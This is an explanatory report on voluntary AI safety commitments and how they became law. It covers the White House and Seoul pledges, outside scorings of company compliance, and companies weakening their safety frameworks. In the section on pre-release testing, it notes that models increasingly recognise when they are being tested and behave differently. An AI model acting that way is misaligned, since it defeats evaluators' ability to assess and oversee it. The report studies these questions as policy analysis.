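# Voluntary AI safety commitments: where they fell short and how binding obligations followed

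## What voluntary commitments are and why they came first

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a public promise by a company about how it will build, test or release its AI models. No law requires the promise, and no authority is responsible for enforcing it. Since 2023, the companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, have made such promises at the White House, at international summits and in their own documents. A binding obligation is a legal duty, and a public authority or court can act when a company breaches it. By December 2026, the European Union and several US states had written some of these promises into law, while the US federal government and the United Kingdom still relied mostly on voluntary agreements.

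A commitment can be called binding and still be voluntary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed an accord on AI safety that Trump called "morally binding", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary because the White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

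### Frontier models, tests and safety frameworks

A general-purpose AI model handles many kinds of task, from writing code to answering questions in biology. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models, and the companies that train them are frontier developers. Lawmakers needed a more precise threshold than "most capable", and they mostly based it on the amount of computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine laws, bills and sets of commitments, puts the threshold for the EU's heaviest duties at 10²⁵ operations and California's threshold at 10²⁶. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so most companies' safety plans include measures against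 theft.

Before a release, developers test for abilities that could do severe harm, above all help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. The simplest test is a fixed set of scored questions. In red-teaming, people play the attacker and look for ways around the model's safeguards. An uplift trial measures how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model's help. Anthropic ran such trials for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). None of these methods can show that a model is safe. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a red team's failure to find problems does not show that the risk is low. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Developers usually publish the results in a system card, a report released with the model that also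 covers its training and limits.

A safety framework is a document in which a company states in advance how it will respond to such results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. The core promise is that if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, certain protections will be in place. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) credits the general form of these "if-then commitments" to the AI policy writer Holden Karnofsky. The level of ability that triggers the protections is called a capability threshold.

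OpenAI's framework shows how a voluntary commitment works. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known threat. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk, and OpenAI itself judges what counts as sufficient. At the "Critical" threshold, where for instance a model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, the safeguards must already be in place during development.

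Twelve companies had published a safety framework by December 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts nine that include conditions for halting a release and eight that include conditions for halting development. All twelve frameworks provide for later changes.

### Degrees of obligation, and four questions

Laws can regulate safety frameworks more or less strictly. The lightest requirement is that a company publish a framework, with contents of its own choosing. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, goes further by requiring a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. A developer that departs from its framework therefore breaks the law, although it still chooses the thresholds.

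Under the EU's AI Act, people outside the AI companies help set the standard. The Act states a few broad duties, and a code of practice drafted by working groups under independent experts fills in the detail. For example, a company that signs the code must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but the duties in the Act are mandatory.

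The most far-reaching measure is a government power to block models, which Anthropic (2026) proposed in June 2026 for cases of catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass death, injury or very large damage. A government agency could bar a developer from deploying further models until it had fixed specific failings, such as a missing risk report or an outside evaluator's finding that the danger remained significant. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict models already in use. One variant would require the agency to go to court first, to guard against overreach.

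Because a rule can be strict in one respect and loose in another, four questions tell more about it than the word "binding" does:

- Who writes the standard?
- Who checks whether the company meets it?
- What follows a breach?
- Can anyone stop a release?

The checker may be the developer, a government office, or an independent evaluator, which is an outside body that tests the company's models or reviews its safety claims. Pre-release review is testing by a government or independent evaluator before the public gets the model. Some laws also require developers to report critical safety incidents, such as the theft of model weights or a loss of control that causes injury, so that the authorities can learn of them without waiting for an inspection. In the United States, Congress can override state law, which is called preemption, so California's answers to the four questions hold only as long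 as Congress allows.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below them, in the wording that the UK government published. Each company writes its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate". Only the company can stop a release, even though it stands to earn from it. No outside body has a duty to check whether the company keeps its promise, and there is no penalty for breaking it.

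### The case for starting with pledges

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that nobody can foresee a new technology's effects while it is still easy to change, and that by the time the effects are clear, the technology is entrenched and changing it is slow and expensive. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI, in which governments may lock in measures that do not work if they act early, but may leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

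In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), uses the Collingridge dilemma to explain why the company did not press for detailed rules at first. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic believed AI might one day help someone make a biological weapon that could threaten millions, but did not know what form the risks would take, how best to test for them or what would reduce them. Regulators often know less than the companies they oversee, a point he credits to the economist Friedrich Hayek. He argues that a law written then could easily have created paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore settled on transparency rules that would require developers to disclose their safety procedures, tests and serious incidents, and legislators could later use that evidence to target specific risks.

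Amodei was writing with hindsight, as head of a company that the rules would cover, and his essay goes on to ask for binding rules because he thinks the risks have now arrived. His argument also supports voluntary commitments slightly less than it may seem to, because it is a case for disclosure before detailed regulation, and "should have to disclose" describes a legal duty. Anthropic backed state laws of that kind in 2025. Pledges could still provide some disclosure while no law required it.

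In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written from the Paris AI summit of February 2025, the forecaster Peter Wildeford gave a fuller defence of pledges as such. He wrote that safety rules in many industries develop in a cycle. A single company adopts an internal policy, as Anthropic did. Governments and several companies then agree on broad goals, as at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul. Firms work out how to meet the goals, and the methods that work become best practice. If too few firms follow it, or if it falls short, lawmakers make it compulsory and may add to it. Early airlines, for example, adopted technical standards through their trade associations, and US aviation regulation later built on those standards.

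On this view, a trial run matters because bad rules are hard to undo. Wildeford's example is the National Environmental Policy Act, a US law whose reviews sometimes take more than four years and have delayed clean energy projects. He also argued that existing law still applied to AI while companies relied on pledges. When a consultant used a cloned voice of President Biden to discourage people from voting, regulators imposed a $6 million fine under a 1991 law on robocalls. Courts in negligence cases also often consider what comparable firms do, so a safety practice that begins as a promise can become the standard for the whole industry, including companies that never made the promise.

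Voluntary commitments were also faster, since a company can publish a policy without waiting for a parliament. Karnofsky's conditional form let people prepare for a danger without first agreeing on whether it was close. Few supporters saw pledges as the final arrangement. The companies that joined the White House commitments intended them to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Within days, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, called them a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation, in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

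Part of this worked out as its supporters had hoped. CSIS found the same four measures across the laws, bills and commitments it compared: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. It calls these measures a "minimum common denominator". Much the same companies, academics and campaign groups had worked on all of these texts, which largely explains the similarity. State bills that mirrored what companies already did became law, and the most demanding ones failed. This suggests a drawback, because if lawmakers can pass mainly what the industry already practises, the first laws will go only about as far as the industry's early promises.

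Pledges were less successful at informing regulators. In February 2026, after more than two years of frameworks and system cards, policymakers still had limited access to information about how developers test their models and how well the safeguards work, according to Bengio and colleagues. That is unsurprising when each company chooses what to reveal. A company may also reveal less later. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* gives this as a reason for legislation, because developers cannot withdraw legally required disclosure as their models grow more powerful.

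### The objection that companies can break them

Critics objected to voluntary commitments before it was clear whether companies would keep them. Soon after the Seoul summit, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36* warned that companies "can violate them without serious repercussions" and that even well-meaning firms would be tempted by profit. It cited Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two former OpenAI board members, who had just argued that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves.

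Wildeford, though sympathetic to pledges, argued that each company has a reason to break them. If every company keeps to strong safety practices, all of them gain from lower risk and public trust, but a company that cuts corners while the others hold back moves faster and spends less. His example was Google, which announced in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance and dropped that commitment in early 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. A later assessment, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), credits the leading developers with investing more in safety than any law required. It still rates their voluntary commitments as "failing" on four of six measures and "strained" on the other two, in part because companies revise them on their own and answer to no outside forum.

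Defenders of pledges usually reply that nobody should rely on them alone. The Center for AI Safety accepted this in the same newsletter, calling company frameworks useful as one part of "defense in depth", which means using several independent layers of protection so that when one fails, another still holds. Vaccines, masks and hand-washing, for example, together slow an infection that none of them stops alone. A company that breaks a pledge can also lose the trust of its staff, its customers and the officials who might regulate it, and it may face a claim for deception if it used the pledge to sell a product or reassure shareholders.

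The strength of this reply depends on whether the other layers exist, and in mid-2024 they were thin. The EU had only just enacted its AI Act, California's governor vetoed the state's first frontier AI bill in September, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety lasted only until January 2025. For US developers especially, the pledge was for a time the main layer, and the consequences of breaking it depended on how closely the public and the government were watching.

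### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

- July 2023: Leading AI companies agree to the White House's voluntary commitments.
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes the first company safety framework.
- October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order that requires developers to share safety results with the US government.
- November 2023: At Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the EU issue a joint declaration on AI risks.
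- 21 May 2024: The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) makes public the promises of sixteen companies; four more join later.
- June 2024: The EU enacts its AI Act.
- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down.
- January 2025: President Trump revokes Biden's order.
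- February 2025: Around the Paris summit, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 release safety frameworks.
- July 2025: The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes out.
- September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signs the RAISE Act, a similar transparency law.
- December 2025: Trump orders a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- January 2026: SB 53 takes effect.
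- April 2026: Anthropic restricts access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities by the thousand.
- First half of 2026: Illinois lawmakers approve SB 315, which makes outside evaluation compulsory.
- June 2026: A White House executive order invites developers to give the government access to models before release, on a voluntary basis.
- June 2026: Anthropic calls for a government power to block dangerous models.
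- 2 August 2026: The European Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act begin, by the date in BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research institute's briefing.
- 29 September 2026: Trump and the leaders of six companies sign the White House accord.
- December 2026: The EU and several US states have enforceable duties; the US federal government and the UK still rely largely on agreement.

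## The 2023 White House commitments and what companies did about them

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight commitments on AI. These were the first major pledges by leading AI companies to a government. The White House published a three-page text with three headings: safety, security and trust.

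Two of the commitments come under safety. The companies promised that their own staff and outside experts would red-team major new models. The tests were to cover cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, what a model can do with tools or physical systems, whether it can copy itself, and societal harms such as bias. The companies also promised to "work toward" sharing information with each other and with governments about dangerous abilities and attempts to get round safeguards.

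Under the security commitments, the companies agreed to protect the weights of unreleased models. Only staff who needed the weights for their jobs would have access, and each company would run a programme to detect theft or sabotage by its own people. The companies also agreed to reward outsiders who report flaws, for example through a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay for each flaw found.

The other four concern trust. The companies promised to develop watermarks or provenance data (hidden marks or attached records that show where a file came from) so that people could recognise AI-made images and sound. They would publish a report on each significant new model, covering its abilities, limits, suitable uses and safety tests. They would also research societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

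The commitments vary considerably in how firmly they bind a company. Whether a bug bounty covers a company's AI models is a yes-or-no question, but almost any company could say it is "protecting children", which is part of the seventh commitment. The watermarking commitment applies only to products introduced after the company has developed its watermark, so the company decides when the duty begins. Companies have to publish their tests for dangerous abilities only as far as they think it responsible. None of the eight commitments obliges a company to hold back a model, whatever its red team finds, and companies did not promise to do so until Seoul, a year later.

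### Who signed, and which models counted

Eight more companies signed on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, after launching its Apple Intelligence product, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

The July text limited the commitments that mention particular models to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and it listed GPT-4, Claude 2 and other models of the day as examples of that frontier. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, called this explicit focus on frontier models notable. The limit excluded every model then on the market. A company that signed but never overtook its strongest rivals could also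 avoid ever releasing a model that the red-teaming or reporting commitments covered.

That would have made little sense for the September group, few of whom were competing to build the world's most capable model. The White House changed the wording for them to cover any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. A new Cohere model that was more capable than Cohere's previous one would count even if it was less capable than GPT-4. Under either wording, a company could release a model without any red-teaming if it only matched an existing one.

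The commitments were to last only until regulation covered the same issues, but the text does not specify whose regulation would count, so it is unclear whether a law in California or the EU would end them. Wang and colleagues point out that President Trump's repeal of Biden's executive order in January 2025 did not undo the commitments.

Of the four questions, only the one about authorship has much of an answer. The administration developed the commitments and consulted twenty other governments, including Australia and the United Kingdom, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). It assigned nobody to check whether companies kept the commitments, and nobody outside a company could stop a release. The administration also announced no penalty for breaking the commitments, as with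 the accord of September 2026.

### How researchers scored sixteen companies

No official body was checking whether companies kept their commitments, so journalists and academics did. On the first anniversary, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less evidence that companies were sharing information or helping outsiders report flaws. Several people interviewed for Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* still thought the commitments were a good first step.

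In August 2025, Wang, Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani published the first comprehensive assessment. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' own words and scored sixteen companies on each, making 480 judgements. They accepted only what companies had themselves published by the end of 2024, such as system cards, security policies and blog posts, and excluded leaks and press reports. An AI search tool helped them find documents, which they then read themselves. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they scored the company's flagship.

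Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 items. They agreed on 363, about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The two disagreed mainly because the commitments were vaguely worded and it was unclear how the wording applied to each company.

OpenAI's result on protecting model weights shows how the percentages arise. That commitment has three indicators:

- Does the company keep the weights in a secure environment? Yes: OpenAI had described secure research environments that protect them.
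- Does it run a programme to detect insider threats? The researchers found no evidence, so the answer was no.
- Does it limit access to staff who need it? Yes: OpenAI had described an internal service, AccessManager, that controls who can reach sensitive resources, including weights.

Two points out of three is a score of 67%. Across all eight commitments, OpenAI earned 25 of 30 points, or 83%, the highest score in the study. The overall score counts every indicator equally, so public reporting, with seven indicators, counts more than twice as much as weight security, with three. A company that disclosed nothing about securing its model weights could still score 90%.

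### What the scores were

The sixteen companies together earned 256 of the 480 points, an average of 53%. (Different versions of the paper give averages between 52% and 54%; this figure comes from the full table of scores.) Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The averages for the commitments varied even more than those for the companies:

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
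|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Outside reporting of flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% |

The result on model weights is the most worrying, because a developer cannot monitor a stolen copy. Eleven companies scored zero, including Meta, IBM and Nvidia, and no company had a perfect record. Only Anthropic disclosed an insider-threat programme that covered its models. Palantir is among the eleven zeros in the study's headline result, but it has full marks by default in the detailed table because it does not develop frontier models. With those full marks included, the average is 23%.

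Companies did better on public reporting overall, but the results varied by indicator. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which they had strong commercial reasons to publicize. Only five reported safety evaluations that met the researchers' standard, and only five reported the results of adversarial testing. Microsoft, IBM and Nvidia published safety evaluations but did not meet the standard because their tests did not cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

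On information sharing, every company earned a point for belonging to a consortium set up by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government. Both had signed agreements giving the institute access to new models before and after release.

The low score for outside reporting of flaws is surprising, because companies can benefit when outsiders find their bugs. Wang and colleagues connect the score with earlier research on company policies, which found that unclear legal protection deters outside researchers from testing models at all.

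The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Inflection was an exception in the July group, scoring 37%. The September group had slightly less time, but both groups had at least fifteen months, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the July group's business better.

The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Membership earned each of them two information-sharing points, worth about seven percentage points, but they led the other ten companies by more than thirty.

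### What the scores cannot show

A zero in this study means that the researchers found too little public evidence, not that a company had broken its word. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, promised publication. A company might guard its weights well and have good reason to keep quiet about it, because a detailed account of its security could help an attacker. Wang and colleagues accept this but point out that at least one company had publicly met each of the three weight-security indicators. Others could probably reveal more without harming their security.

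The scores can also overstate what companies did. The researchers relied on companies' own statements and did not inspect their internal practices, so a company that described a good programme but ran a poor one would still score well. Some points were for commitments that did not apply to the company. Anthropic received full marks for watermarking because it does not make models that produce images or sound, and seven of Palantir's fourteen points were of this kind. Such points largely explain why watermarking scored so far above the other commitments, although companies that do make image or sound models also scored well on it.

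Other scoring decisions could reasonably have gone the other way. Salesforce received no credit for nineteen internal red-teaming exercises because it had not shown that they covered the promised risks. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers credited any constructive step, even where a company's other conduct undermined it, and they doubted that such broad promises mean much.

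The study also cannot show what the commitments changed, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and no comparison with similar companies that did not sign. The first signatories' high scores could mean that the pledges worked, but they are equally consistent with frontier developers red-teaming their models without the pledges. The study does show that seventeen months after the first companies signed, an outsider who looked hard could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised.

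### Where disclosure has gone since

Klyman and Bommasani also work on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which regularly assesses how much AI companies disclose. A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which others build products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators. These cover the data, labour and computing power used to build a model, its abilities and risks, and its use by the public. Some overlap with the White House commitments, such as whether a company discloses how it protects model weights from theft or names the outsiders who tested a model before release. The Index measures openness in general and does not test whether companies kept their pledges.

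The Index's average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in the December 2025 edition. Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI 14, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon each lost six or fewer. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, and xAI and Midjourney tied for the lowest score, 14. Neither xAI nor Midjourney discloses anything about its models' risks or what it does to reduce them, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

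Some of the fall comes from changes to the index. The researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025, made several of them stricter and added four companies, all of which scored below the average. Participation also affects the scores. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and much of that year's improvement came from facts the companies published for the first time in response. In 2025 only 30% of the companies the researchers approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The researchers compiled the evidence themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and xAI.

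But that is only part of the explanation, because Meta and OpenAI submitted reports and still fell sharply. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer that finished among the top three, published the computation, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

The Index also covers the safety reports that the White House signatories had promised. Companies usually publish evaluations of abilities and risks, but often with too little detail for others to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer.

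Signing the 2023 commitments was a poor predictor of transparency. Two of the three most transparent companies, Writer and AI21 Labs, had never signed. The third, IBM, had signed but scored only 53% in the White House study and zero on weight security. All three sell mainly to businesses. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the Index all finished in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. If so, public scoring can put some pressure on the worst performers but gives companies such as OpenAI and Google little reason to disclose much more.

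### Three recommendations for future commitments

Wang and colleagues conclude that both the design of the commitments and the companies' conduct were at fault, and they recommend three changes. Each commitment should set a specific goal and state what evidence would show that a company had met it. The 2023 commitments include internal and external red-teaming, for instance, but don't indicate how much would be enough. The detail could go in an appendix to keep the public statement short and readable.

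Voluntary commitments should also be targeted to each company. The White House asked much the same of a chipmaker, a data contractor and the developers of frontier models, so some companies promised to guard model weights when they produced few. The commitments on sexual-abuse imagery that the White House obtained in 2024 were better targeted, because Meta and Microsoft took on different tasks suited to the platforms they run.

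Finally, the public should be able to verify that companies keep their commitments. Wang and colleagues suggest that each company publish a report six months after signing that sets out what it did for every commitment and, ideally, what it would not have done otherwise. Some signatories had published accounts of their progress, but the researchers disagreed with parts of them. Meta, for example, counted publicly released material as sharing information with other companies and governments. The researchers preferred Anthropic's web page, which lists each of its commitments beside the actions it has taken. Outsiders can check those actions, although the page does not prove that Anthropic met its commitments.

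## The Seoul commitments and the safety frameworks companies later rewrote

Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. This made the commitments easier to check than the White House commitments in one respect, since anyone could see whether a company had published its framework by then.

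The text published by the UK government lists eight undertakings. A company would assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It would set thresholds at which severe risks became intolerable, explain how it had chosen them and give examples of situations that would cross them. It would describe the safeguards meant to keep a model's risks below the thresholds. If a model reached a threshold, the company would continue only if it judged that safeguards would bring the remaining risk back below it. If no safeguards could do that, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

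Companies also promised to give staff the responsibility and resources for this work, to report publicly on it, and to explain what part outsiders played in checking it. They could withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. According to a closing note, it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

A sentence near the top of the Seoul commitments allows that, because the science is changing, companies' approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII" may evolve, provided that the companies publicly explain the changes and their reasons. Because the promise not to deploy a dangerous model is in paragraph IV, a company can argue that it may rewrite even that promise and still comply, as long as it explains why.

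### Who published, and who did not

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had safety frameworks by August 2024. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, G42 and xAI released theirs around the time of the Paris summit. Nine days after the deadline, the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the sixteen original signatories and judged that ten had not fulfilled every part of the promise. It gave six companies an F and Anthropic the highest grade, a B-minus.

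Meta and xAI were among the ten even though both had published something. xAI's document was only a draft. The company set itself a deadline of 10 May 2025 to finish it and also missed that date, as Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. The final version came out in August.

Four more companies, Magic, Nvidia, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined after Seoul, bringing the total to twenty. Twelve of them have published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six have not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Whether those two kept the promise depends on how strictly one reads it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness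 in China* counts both as failures, which brings the number of failures to eight.

Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). By then they were more than a year late.

### How outsiders graded the frameworks

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies across 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in six areas, including safety frameworks. Each expert graded the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator. A company's overall grade is the average of its grades in the six areas.

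In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI read only the twelve published frameworks and scored each on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and up to 100% for a full and firm commitment, so "we will" earned more than "we may consider". One researcher scored most of the criteria, a second scored those on governance, and two others checked the results for consistency.

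Five companies appear in both studies and have a framework:

| Company | Overall grade, Future of Life Institute | Grade for its framework, Future of Life Institute | Score for its framework, Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | 34% |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 20% |
| Meta | D+ | C- | 21% |
| xAI | F | D | 16% |

Stelling and colleagues scored the other seven frameworks between 8% for Cohere and 24% for G42, and the median for all twelve was 18%.

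The percentages are low partly because of the standard used. Aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their practices, and Stelling and colleagues call their criteria aspirational. They therefore also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best of its competitors' existing provisions on every criterion. So companies could do much better without inventing anything, especially in governance, where banks and airlines already use risk committees and internal audits. Only G42 had a formal management committee for AI risk, and seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit.

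Measured against the Seoul promise, the frameworks' most important weakness is their thresholds. A framework ought to state how much risk the company will accept, for instance as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. Every company scored below 25% on this. The Seoul text had asked for thresholds whose breach people could assess, but most companies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no condition that an outsider could test. Safeguards against losing control of a model scored even lower, with a median of 6%.

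Like the scores for the White House commitments, both gradings rely mainly on what companies say about themselves. They are also not fully independent of each other, because the Future of Life Institute took its indicators for frameworks, and some of its evidence, from SaferAI. SaferAI had also helped to write G42's framework, which came third. The Institute is also an advocate. When it released the index, its chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies "are sprinting toward a cliff", as Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Still, the experts set the grades themselves, and Stelling and colleagues published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check them.

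### Firm wording that became optional

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed eight frameworks with conditions for halting a release in its March 2025 edition and nine in its December edition. The addition was xAI's final framework, which Stelling and colleagues found to be weaker than xAI's earlier draft. The higher count doesn't establish that frameworks became stricter, because it measures how many contain such conditions and not how firm the conditions are.

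In its February draft, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in an emergency. In the final version in August, it wrote that it "may" do these things. It also dropped the draft's specific capability thresholds. In July, xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded those thresholds. The company gave no clear reason for removing them, so outsiders could not tell whether it did so because of Grok 4.

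Google DeepMind's framework similarly lost detail between its second and third versions. One threshold in the second version covered a model that substantially speeds up AI research, with a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as the example. The third version compares the pace with "historical rates" and gives no number. It also replaces the names of the three internal councils that oversee the framework with the phrase "appropriate governance function". A new provision lets the company consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models when deciding whether to release it.

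Some of these changes may be sensible corrections, and a company can tighten its internal practice while simplifying its public document. A change log with reasons would let outsiders distinguish these cases from weakened commitments. The Seoul text required companies to explain changes of approach publicly, so on this point an unexplained rewrite is harder to defend than a drastic but explained one.

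### Anthropic and the promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, and each level of dangerous capability required matching safeguards. If capabilities grew faster than Anthropic could build the safeguards, the company had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The promise applied even if Anthropic's competitors did not pause.

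Anthropic had qualified the promise before dropping it. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent protection. It reasoned that its own model would then add only a little risk.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute describe what is left as a "consideration" of pausing that depends on what competitors do. In place of the old commitment, Anthropic offered more disclosure and outside review. The policy opens with recommendations for the whole industry, followed by a roadmap of safety goals and a long section on risk reports, which outside reviewers are to examine. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors.

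Anthropic told *Business Insider* that the change was due to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. This is a safety argument as well as a commercial one. If one careful developer stops while several less careful ones continue, dangerous models will still be built, and the careful developer will have less influence over how the industry handles them.

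Critics replied that people had relied on the promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the new version on the online forum LessWrong, accepts that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this. One reader answered that it was more than an impression, because Anthropic employees had explicitly said so more than a dozen times. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers concluded that the company had broken its commitments, and that some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

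Anthropic has a reasonable defence under the Seoul text because it announced the change and explained it at length. In a later revision of their paper, Stelling and colleagues contrast this with the unexplained edits at xAI and Google DeepMind. The critics have a stronger case about the purpose of the promise. A promise to pause matters only when a company has reasons not to pause, and competition is the main one. Anthropic cited competitive pressure as grounds for withdrawing a promise that was meant to hold under that pressure.

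METR's *Published company policies* lists four further versions of the policy between April and July 2026. Version 3.4, in force from 8 July, keeps the appendix on competitors.

### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

Under its first framework, OpenAI rated a model's risk after applying safeguards as low, medium, high or critical. The company could deploy only models rated medium or lower, and only models rated high or lower "can be developed further", as the March 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes the framework.

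In April 2025 OpenAI replaced this scale with its current High and Critical thresholds, which refer to a model's abilities before safeguards. It also removed persuasion and radiological and nuclear weapons from the framework's tracked risk categories. The most disputed addition was a clause that allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

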